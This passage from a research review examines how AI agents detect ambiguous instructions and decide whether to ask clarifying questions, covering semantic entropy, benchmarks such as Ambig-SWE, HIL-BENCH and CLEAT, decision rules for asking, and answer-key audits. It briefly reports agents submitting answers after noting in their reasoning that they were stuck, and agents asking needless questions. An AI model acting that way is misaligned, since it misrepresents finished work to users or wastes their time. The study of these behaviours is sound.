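Pu and colleagues prioritised removing information that was both essential and hard to guess, whereas people usually leave out what they think the reader already knows. Their results are therefore closer to a stress test than to an estimate of how often ordinary requests fail. The manager who asks for a list of top customers, for example, may have discussed recent spending with her team that morning. Test environments seldom contain such clues, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that real organisations offer context that would help an agent identify the right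 object.

Automatic deletion can also produce instructions that nobody would write. Deleting the words "horizontally centered" from the spreadsheet task turned one requirement into "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is always true. Wen and colleagues have the best evidence that their shortened questions are realistic. When they asked GPT-4o to distinguish these from questions that people had written, it was right 58% and 54% of the time in two attempts, little better than guessing. But their choice of what to remove is based on three junior researchers and one type of agent.

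All these experiments also assume that the original instruction is what the user wants. This assumption lets researchers mark thousands of runs automatically, but it excludes users who haven't decided what they want. In the benchmarks, the user always wanted something specific, such as sky blue headers, a line count or the 18-to-34 age group. Ji and colleagues concede that an agent may occasionally take a defensible action that their tests don't credit. Defensible alternatives are probably common with broader requests such as "a suitable summary".

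The success rates therefore measure how often agents recover one particular intention, and users may accept a much larger share of the results. Someone who asked for sky blue might be just as happy with a slightly different shade, but users would probably not accept the deletion of the wrong branch. Researchers could measure the difference by asking people who wrote the vague instructions which results they would accept.

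## Experiments on whether disagreement between copies reveals ambiguity

A vote discards the minority answers, but those answers may be the first sign that an instruction is unclear. If some copies rank the manager's customers by revenue and others by number of orders, the harness could stop and ask her which she meant. Researchers have tested this idea on factual questions, database queries and short programming tasks. It works when copies interpret the instruction differently, but they often all interpret it the same way.

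### Measuring the spread

The harness runs several copies of the agent with the same instruction and groups the outputs that mean or do the same thing. Two emails with the same list but different greetings belong in one group. For text, a common test is whether each output implies the other, according to a language model. Programs belong together if they give the same results on the same inputs. The harness then calculates how widely the copies are spread over the groups, usually as the entropy

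H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of copies in group i. When the groups represent meanings, researchers call this semantic entropy.

Suppose that 60% of copies rank the customers by revenue, 30% by orders and 10% by recent spending. The entropy is 1.3 bits, and a harness running five copies would detect a disagreement 92% of the time. If every copy ranks by revenue, the entropy is zero whatever the manager meant, and she gets the revenue list without being asked which ranking she wants. The method can therefore flag Pu and colleagues' divergent instructions, on which runs had mixed results, but it may miss many of the outcome-critical ones, on which every run failed, if the runs failed in the same way.

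Copies can also disagree when the instruction is clear, because some made a mistake or because several answers are acceptable. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Don't You Know?* with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, one asks for any of several right answers, and one lacks a necessary detail, such as the region or year.

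Most measures of uncertainty rose when several answers were right. If a model is equally likely to give any of N good answers, the entropy is log₂ N, so a request to name a desert animal scores higher the more desert animals the model can name. When a question was missing a detail, the five models usually settled on one reading and answered it consistently. Their uncertainty was lower than when they got a clear question wrong. A harness that used the spread of answers to detect ambiguity would tend to ask the user to clarify the desert animal request and overlook the missing detail.

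The models pointed out the missing detail or asked about it in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of the five never did. But the prompt told them to give only a short answer with no extra text, which probably discouraged questions.

### Errors that every copy repeats

Factual questions have an answer key, so researchers can use them to measure how often unanimous copies are wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's standard answer is wrong and 15 more randomly sampled answers all mean the same thing. This definition is strict. If each sample had a 95% chance of repeating the error, all 15 would repeat it only 46% of the time, but five copies would all repeat it 77% of the time. A harness that compares five copies will therefore miss many errors that don't count as self-consistent.

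Tan and colleagues tested nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

The table below shows how well several detectors separated right answers from wrong ones, for four models and two sets of questions. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

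| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, because an answer repeated across 15 samples has almost no spread. The other detectors also did worse even though they don't compare samples, which is more informative. Adding a second model helped. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This result is encouraging for mixed groups of models, but it comes from a single pair.

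Newer models reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this reasoning by running two Qwen3 models with it switched on and off. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. On all five benchmarks, each model's wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on a ten-option test, the chance of a match rose from 59% to 77%.

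Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement still predicted correctness well, with an AUROC of 0.83 with reasoning and 0.89 without it for the larger model on four of the benchmarks. Althoubi also cites an audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where its answers agreed more than 80% of the time. That figure is less certain, because students ran the tests and didn't log the model versions.

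Some agreement between copies comes from the layout of the prompt. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions in several layouts, for example with the options reordered. On a medical benchmark, the models they describe gave different answers to more than half of the questions when the layout changed, although overall accuracy barely changed. On one question about a pregnant patient, Llama3-8B's answer depended on the order of the options, while a version of the model trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Varying the layout would show that the first model was uncertain, but it would not reveal the second model's mistake.

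### Ignorance or an open instruction

When copies disagree, the harness needs to know why. If the instruction is open, it should ask the user, but if the copies are making random mistakes, a vote or a better model may be enough. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a way to separate these causes. A model writes several clarified versions of the input, each of which settles the ambiguity differently, and then answers each version several times. The total spread of the answers Y divides into two parts:

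H(Y) = I(Y; C) + H(Y | C).

I(Y; C) measures how much the answers depend on the clarification C, and so how ambiguous the instruction is. H(Y | C) is the average spread in the answers that remains after clarification, which mostly reflects gaps in the model's knowledge.

Suppose that copies produce three different customer lists, again in the proportions 60/30/10. If the copies chose different rankings, and copies with the same ranking always agree, the first part is 1.3 bits and the second is zero. If instead the manager specified revenue and the copies added up the invoices differently, the first part is zero and the second is 1.3 bits. The total is the same in both cases, so a harness that measured only the total could not distinguish them.

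Having the model write out clarifications may also reveal a misreading that all the copies share. Even if every copy defaults to ranking by revenue, the model may still list number of orders and recent spending when the harness prompts it for possible readings.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that the answers are unnecessary and can mislead. A model that knows little about a subject may make the same guess for two different readings, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer one reading differently when the wording changes, which looks like ambiguity. They therefore group the clarifications by meaning, estimate how likely each reading is, and calculate the entropy of the readings.

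They compared the scores with existing labels of which questions are ambiguous, using questions about facts, images and databases. Their method had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that used answers and 0.58 for asking the model directly. An AUROC of 0.63 means that, given one ambiguous and one clear question, their method would rank them correctly only 63% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the factual questions, its AUROC was 0.72, about the same as that of Hou and colleagues' method. It also uses 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens than the methods that generate answers.

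An agent deciding whether to interrupt someone should still consider whether the possible interpretations lead to different answers. Nahum and colleagues count a question as ambiguous even if the answers match, because a later question might depend on the difference. For example, the world's tallest building may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. But if the manager's customers come out in the same order by revenue and by number of orders, asking her to choose between those rankings would waste her time.

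Sampling answers to the original question works worse. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) found that semantic entropy predicted the ambiguity labels on the same collection of factual questions, AmbigQA, with an AUROC of just 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B. Classifiers trained on the model's internal states reached 0.71 to 0.73, so those states contained information about ambiguity that the sampled answers did not reveal.

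Rewording the question for each copy might bring out more disagreement, but a model's paraphrase can resolve the ambiguity before the harness measures it, just as it can before a vote. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead used small mechanical edits, such as swapping in a dictionary synonym or adding "Hey so" at the start. These edits raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguity to between 0.62 and 0.64 for three groups of small models, while sampling answers or asking the models directly never exceeded 0.59.

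The labels may account for some of these low scores. AmbigQA reports that more than half of a set of natural questions were ambiguous. One was "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which has "anagram" and "dyslexia" as accepted answers. Most people would probably expect "anagram". A detector that treats the question as unambiguous is marked wrong, but an assistant that asked which meaning the user intended would be tiresome.

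### Running programs against each other

Programs are easier to compare than sentences because a harness can run them. In *ClarifyGPT* (2023), a model writes several programs from one description, and the harness runs them on the same inputs. If all the outputs match, the method treats the description as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it picks one program from each group with matching outputs and asks the model to write a question for the user based on how these programs differ.

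For example, a description might be "remove duplicate occurrences," with the list 1, 2, 2, 3 as input. One program keeps a single 2 and returns 1, 2, 3, while another removes both and returns 1, 3. The disagreement shows what the user needs to clarify. But if the test inputs contain no repeated numbers, the programs will agree and the harness won't send the user a clarifying question.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, measured how often such conflicts occur by rewriting clear programming tasks to make them ambiguous. On one set of 164 tasks, pairs of GPT-4 programs behaved differently 14% of the time with the clear descriptions and 28% with the ambiguous ones. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 7% to 17%. On a harder set, pairs of programs from CodeLlama, a much weaker model, differed about 50% of the time whether or not the description was clear, presumably because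 most of its programs were wrong.

On GPT-4's figures, comparing two programs reveals little about whether their description is ambiguous. If a fifth of descriptions are ambiguous, disagreement raises the chance of ambiguity from 20% to 33%, and agreement lowers it only to 17%. Comparing more programs would catch more disagreements, including more caused by coding mistakes.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) offers a better way to separate coding mistakes from ambiguity. A model first proposes questions about the description, each with two plausible answers. The method discards questions that are irrelevant or that the description already settles. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs assuming each answer, and the harness runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. The method keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two programs in each group agree and the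 two groups' results differ. Requiring agreement within each group filters out isolated coding mistakes, and comparing the groups shows whether the user's answer would change the program.

The experiment used 419 underspecified tasks and 80 clear ones, and allowed up to five questions per task. The benchmark lists the questions an agent should ask about each underspecified task. The figures are averages for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini.

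| How the agent finds questions | Share of its questions that were on the list | Share of listed questions it asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 42% | 19% |
| A separate agent looks for gaps | 33% | 24% |
| Programs from the original description disagree | 17% | 28% |
| Programs that assume different answers disagree | 45% | 38% |

Unaided disagreement found more of the listed questions than asking the model directly, but five out of six of the questions it produced were not useful by the benchmark's standard. Fang and colleagues' method did better on both counts, though it missed 62% of the listed questions. The benchmark scores questions against this list, so a sensible question that its creators didn't think of counts against the agent.

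### Asking directly, or using a separate agent

Performance on direct questions depends heavily on how researchers ask them. When Yang and colleagues asked older models whether a description was ambiguous, the models usually answered yes. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of descriptions containing a word with two meanings, but only 51% of the descriptions it flagged were ambiguous. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous descriptions, a model that flagged everything would do about as well.

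Fang and colleagues instead let each model choose between asking a question and writing the program. GPT-5.5 asked few questions. Of those, 59% were on the list, but they covered only 15% of it. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, models seem to raise more false alarms when the prompt draws attention to ambiguity, and to ask few questions when it gives them the option of going ahead with the task.

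A separate agent might avoid this pressure because it doesn't have to write the code. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this on underspecified versions of real software repairs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single agent solved 61.2% of the tasks, while a system with one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code solved 69.4%. In Fang and colleagues' test, however, a separate agent found only slightly more of the listed questions and asked a larger share of unhelpful ones. The two results are compatible, since a few good answers can be enough for a repair to succeed even if many of the questions were unnecessary.

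### What agreement can establish

Agreement shows how stable a model's behaviour is. If 15 independent copies all do the same thing, then with 95% confidence, no more than about 18% of further copies would do otherwise. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 agreeing copies. On a step such as adding up invoices, where there is only one right total and the model is usually right, agreement is also good evidence that the answer is correct.

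When all the copies rank by revenue, their agreement shows only that this is the model's default reading of the manager's message. They would agree just as completely if the message were clear or if they had all misread it. Information from outside the sample could help, such as a record of how often she has accepted the default reading of similar requests.

Having a model review its own work doesn't necessarily supply such information. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. In a medical test, the models that agreed more with their own outputs also reproduced more physician-confirmed mistakes. This correlation among ten models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes.

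## Experiments in which agents may ask questions

An agent can usually find out which ranking the manager meant by asking her, but not from agreement among copies. The question takes some of her time, so the agent should ask only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the harm of interrupting her. Pu and colleagues, whose examples of underspecified requests include "List top customers", state this rule and name three harms: the user loses concentration, the work waits for a reply, and too many questions erode trust. They measure how much the answers help but don't quantify the harm of the interruptions.

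### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong list wastes 20 minutes of the manager's time and answering a question takes her three. The agent gives revenue a 50% chance of being what she meant, number of orders 40% and recent spending 10%. If it goes with its best guess, revenue, she loses ten minutes on average. Her answer would prevent that loss, so asking saves her an average of seven minutes.

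More generally, let p be the probability that the likeliest reading is the intended one, L the loss from a wrong reading, and c the cost of a question. If the answer settles the matter, the agent should ask when

(1 − p)L > c.

With these figures, the agent should ask whenever p is below 85%. If it finds an old report that makes orders 90% likely, the expected loss falls to two minutes, and it should send the orders list without asking.

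An agent needs to be much surer before it takes an action that can't be undone without asking first. If it is about to email a discount to every customer on the list, a mistake might be as bad as losing ten hours, so it should ask unless it is at least 99.5% sure. But if it is preparing a private draft that she could correct in four minutes, a guess with a 50% chance of being right loses two minutes on average, and a question isn't worth her time.

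Here p is the probability that the reading matches what she meant, not the share of copies that adopt it. If five copies each have a question, the harness should pool the questions, since five separate interruptions would take 15 minutes of her time. Once she replies, every copy can work from the same answer, and a vote can again remove random mistakes.

A question can also be informative without being useful. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would tell the agent something about her but wouldn't help it choose, whereas asking when she has to arrive would.

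### How much asking recovers

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided the handling of unclear instructions into three stages: noticing that something is missing, asking for it, and using the reply. They had GPT-4o reduce 500 real reports of software problems, each with tests to check the repair, to vague summaries. Agents received the full report, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user to question, played by GPT-4o with access to the full report. The prompt required the agents to ask questions because they hardly ever did so otherwise.

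After asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 reached 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Such percentages overstate the value of questions, because an agent that asks nothing also solves some of the problems. In a later experiment on 250 shortened reports, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, found that an agent solved 22.4% without asking and 41.6% with the full report. It therefore reached 54% of its full performance without questions. With questions written by GPT-5, it solved 35.6%, which is 86% of full performance but recovers only 69% of the performance lost when the reports were shortened.

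Some agents ask a good question and then make poor use of the reply. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer and searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of the problems for which it had obtained file locations and 55% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% and 38%, respectively. The models chose when to ask, so part of these differences may come from the problems.

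Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. The table shows the results for 100 underspecified tool-use tasks, with three runs each. A task counts as solved if any run succeeded. The gain per question is the rise in percentage points divided by the total number of questions.

| Model | Solved without asking | Solved with questions allowed | Runs in which it asked | Gain per question |
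|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. A model that judged the conversations found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on code repairs, yet its average score for partial progress was seven points higher when it had the option to ask, so differences of a few points in these results may be chance.

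The decision rule depends on how much one more question would add, which can be much less than the average gain. On the tool-use tasks, Pu and colleagues varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When the prompt described a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions in 300 runs and its partial-progress score rose by 16.7 points. With the original prompt, it asked 186 and gained 23.3. With a supervisor waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions thus added about 0.1 points each and the next 80 about 0.03 each, so a user with little time might want the first 62 but not the next 80.

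### Questions that agents don't think to ask

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-BENCH, the experiment with missing goals, context and constraints, so Huang and colleagues estimated how well the agents would have done with answers. When an agent asked a question, the researchers replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the full instruction. This assumes that any question would have obtained all the missing information, and that the agent would then have done as well as if it had had that information from the start.

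On this estimate, answers would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing and from 19.4% to 29.1% when context was missing. When a constraint was missing, the rate would rise only from zero to 3.2%. Since agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the full instruction, they must have asked in only about 4% of the runs with a missing constraint. The small gain reflects how rarely they asked, so it doesn't show that answers about constraints would be useless.

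Pu and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but their missing constraints are of a different kind. On their tool-use tasks, asking questions raised GPT-5.2's success on instructions with missing constraints from 33% to 78%. They count thresholds, filters and definitions as constraints, including what makes a customer a "top" one. An agent can't list the top customers correctly without that definition, and it may notice the gap when it starts to sort them. In AM-BENCH, the constraints are mostly rules about what the agent may open or change. The agent can finish the work without knowing them, so nothing prompts it to ask. The manager would be wise to state such rules at the start.

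### Needless questions and missed ones

An agent that always asks will find most gaps but waste the user's time. *Ambig-SWE* tested for this by giving agents either a full report or a summary and letting them decide whether to ask. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 asked needlessly on 3% of full reports and failed to ask on 18% of summaries. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt. DeepSeek-v2 asked less as the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, and its rate of missed questions rose from 31% to 94%.

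*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of mistake in one score. Its 300 tasks involve repairing code or writing database queries in SQL. People planted three to five gaps in each task, such as a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or a pair of conflicting requirements. A judge model compares each of the agent's questions with the list of gaps. If the question matches a gap, the agent receives the missing information. Otherwise, it learns only that the question was irrelevant.

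Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
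|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database queries* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| *Code repairs* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

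Success collapses partly because the design requires an agent to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 62% chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four only 15% of the time. The figures for individual gaps are therefore a better guide to how well these models ask questions.

Many of the gaps become visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 63% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the data, but 11% when it had to ask questions based on the instruction alone. In 45% of the failures that Elfeki and colleagues classify as alignment failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

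Elfeki and colleagues conclude that each family of models has its own stable way of failing to ask, but the evidence from other benchmarks is less consistent. OpenAI's models found the fewest gaps on Elfeki and colleagues' benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked the most in Pu and colleagues' tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of runs on Pu and colleagues' office tasks but only 11% on code repairs. A model's behavior on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of its behavior on another.

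### How the value of an answer changes during a task

The manager's answer is worth less once the agent has sent the list. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple bound. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. If those actions can't be undone, the value of an answer at time t is at most

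value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

If 60% of the work so far depends on the choice of ranking, her answer is worth at most 40% of its original value. The paper predicts that a missing goal affects nearly everything from the first step, while a missing input, such as a file name, affects fewer steps, and the agent may find it while exploring.

To test this, Gulati and colleagues ran agents on 84 of Pu and colleagues' shortened instructions and supplied the missing information partway through each run, in a user message. They set the message's timing as a percentage of the length of a typical run with full information. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded.

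| Task and missing information | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Code repair, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

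In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through the run was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. In the code repairs, even an answer at 90% helped considerably, probably because an agent can rewrite code. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than never asking, but the code repairs contradict this. The clearest support for the claim comes from answers about inputs in the tool-use tasks, where the success rate was 25% with a very late answer and 33% with none. However, that comparison rests on about 28 cases, so the difference is two or three cases.

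In 300 runs on office tasks where agents could choose whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the tool-use results are a guide, this is late for questions about goals. Some gaps only become apparent when the agent looks at the data, so asking everything at the start would not solve the problem. It makes sense for an agent to ask the manager what "top" means before it starts, but to look through the databases before asking her which one to use.

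### Making agents ask better questions

*ClarEval* (2026) illustrates how much the quality of agents' questions can vary. One instruction used the vague word "organize" for a list of items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder began with less relevant questions and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the items by ID without asking.

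One way to improve an agent's questions is to make a second agent responsible for them, which led to more successful repairs in *Ask or Assume?*. That system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Fang and colleagues tested a version in which the second agent reviews what the first is about to do and steps in if something needs clarifying. This raised Grok 4.5's combined score for precision and recall from 23% to 29%, but barely changed the scores of the three other models. Fang and colleagues' own method includes a simple check on whether the instruction already answers a question. Without this check, the share of GPT-5-mini's questions that were on the benchmark's list fell from 36% to 26%.

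Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig took another approach and trained a small model, CLARITI, to write the questions, using four equally weighted scores. A set of questions scores well if the report doesn't already contain the answers, the questions aren't generic or repetitive, the user could answer them, and they concern information that affects success. The last score gives the most weight to error messages. A set that does badly on an early score gets no reward, so the model can't make up for redundant questions by making them easy to answer.

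The coding agent solved 36.8% of the 250 problems with CLARITI's questions, about the same as with GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1. For one problem, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked nothing. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, success fell to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% without questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent. But something else must have contributed to the drop, because the share of answerable questions had fallen only from 37% to 34%, and the agent solved 29.6% of the problems with questions from GPT-5 nano, 34% of which were also answerable.

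In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward a clarifying question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the right answer. "Could you provide more context?" gets a small reward if the user only repeats herself, while "Which period are you asking about?" gets a large one if the reply identifies the right column of a table. A second reward encourages the model to ask when the user's question is ambiguous and penalises it for asking when the question is clear. Before training, the model gave worse answers when a prompt forced it to ask every time than when a prompt never let it ask.

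After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones in a set of financial questions. Because only 16% of the questions in the set are ambiguous, about three in five of its requests for clarification would concern questions that were already clear.

Elfeki and colleagues used a simpler reward, giving the agent 0.3 points for a relevant question and deducting 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. Under these rewards alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The agent also earned points at the end for the share of gaps it found. Training a model this way on database queries also improved its questions on code repairs, and vice versa.

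### A reward that applies the decision rule

CLEAT, the method that Huang and colleagues illustrate with the two flights, estimates the value of a question directly. It stops a simulated conversation at some point and continues it several times in two ways, with the same model and the same hidden user goal. In some continuations the agent first asks a particular question, and in the others it carries on as it normally would. The estimated value of the question is

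average score after asking − average score after carrying on.

Suppose the right customer list scores 1, a wrong list scores 0, and asking a question deducts 0.15 (three minutes out of 20). Half of the simulated managers mean revenue, which is also the agent's default. For them, the agent scores 1 if it carries on and 0.85 if it asks, so asking lowers the score by 0.15. For the other half, it scores 0 if it carries on and 0.85 if it asks, so asking raises the score by 0.85. On average, asking raises the score by 0.35, or seven minutes, as in the decision rule.

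A small model, the controller, trains on these differences to predict a question's value from the conversation so far. The controller's input doesn't include the user's goal, so it learns the average value across conversations that look alike and can't learn to ask only the managers who don't mean revenue. When the agent is in use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

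The same runs also train the agent. After a question, each continuation's reward is its own score minus the average score of the continuations that carried on without asking. If the agent asks and then ignores the reply, it earns no credit for asking. The controller needs new comparisons as training proceeds, because a question helps the agent less if it gets better at guessing and more if it gets better at using replies.

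With a four-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning, it scored 64%, compared with 50% for the best alternative, but several of its other leads were smaller than the variation between training runs. *CLEAT* also tested the method from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, which rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. It scored 44% on travel planning. This result is consistent with the flight example, in which the agent learns something about the traveller that doesn't affect its choice.

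### Going ahead without asking

An unsure agent can often look for the answer first, which is less burdensome than asking. The Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* did this by exploring the code and then asking only about what they couldn't find.

The agent can also state an assumption and proceed. If it sends the manager a draft that names its choice of ranking at the top, she can correct it before it reaches the team. If this reduces the time lost to a wrong guess from 20 minutes to five, and the guess has a 50% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 2.5 minutes, slightly less than the three minutes a question takes. She can also look at the draft when it suits her, and may find it easier to judge a real list than to answer an abstract question. The saving disappears if she misses the assumption, for example because it is on page 12 of a report that she only skims.

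A third option is to produce several versions. Three copies could each rank the customers by a different measure, and the manager could pick a list in perhaps a minute. The harness would have to assign each copy its measure, since otherwise they might all choose revenue. Extra versions take little work for a short list but a great deal for a redesign of a large program, and three open choices with three options each would require 27 versions.

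Finally, the agent can choose an action that is easy to reverse, such as archiving a branch of code instead of deleting it. Asking, stating an assumption and offering alternatives all require the agent to notice that it has a choice. A reversible action limits the damage even if every copy of the agent has misread the instruction without noticing. But some actions, such as leaking credentials, have no reversible version.

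### Simulated users who know the answer

In most of these experiments, a language model plays the user and can see the full original instruction. *Ambig-SWE* acknowledges that real users may be less cooperative. They may also misunderstand a question, give a vague reply or change their minds. The simulated user loses no time by answering, so the experiments provide much better evidence about how much questions help than about the burden they place on users.

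The simulated user's replies also come from the same text as the answer key, so the experiments measure how well agents retrieve parts of the key by asking good questions. Elfeki and colleagues even require each gap to have a single, unambiguous resolution, which a manager who has never thought about how to rank her customers could not give.

The decision rule can allow for questions that don't produce a usable answer. If a question produces one with probability q, the expected gain from asking is q(1 − p)L. With a 50% chance that revenue is right, a loss of 20 minutes from a wrong list and a three-minute question, asking is worthwhile only if q is above 30%. In the tests of CLARITI, even a user who had the full report could answer only 37% of its questions.

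## Audits of answer keys and human graders

When a benchmark reports that an agent failed 20% of its tasks, the agent disagreed with an answer key or a human grader on those tasks. These disagreements include errors in the key as well as mistakes by the agent. Auditors have found so many errors in answer keys that they may account for most of the remaining failures of strong agents on at least one well-known benchmark.

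### The floor under a measured error rate

Suppose that an output is truly wrong only if it falls outside the acceptable set, which is one of the four definitions of error discussed earlier. Let e be the agent's true error rate and r the share of acceptable outputs that the key rejects. If the key also rejects every bad output, the measured error rate is

e + (1 − e)r.

A perfect agent therefore has a measured error rate of r. The table shows what happens when r is 15%.

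| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of failures that are the key's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 38% |
| 10% | 23.5% | 57% |
| 1% | 15.9% | 94% |
| 0% | 15% | 100% |

If an engineer cut an agent's true error rate from 10% to 1%, the measured rate would fall by only a third. As the agent improves, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of its measured error rate.

Keys can also be too lenient. If the key accepts a share a of the bad outputs, the measured error rate becomes e(1 − a) + (1 − e)r, and the two faults can cancel. With e at 20%, r at 15% and a at 60%, the measured error rate equals the true rate of 20%, even though the key wrongly rejects 12% of all outputs and wrongly accepts another 12%.

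An answer key that is too strict can produce what looks like a common-mode failure. If a task's tests accept only one function name and the instruction doesn't mention it, every copy of the agent will probably fail, and so will a vote among them.

### Three audits of SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its changes pass a set of hidden tests. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, which may differ from what was asked for in the report.

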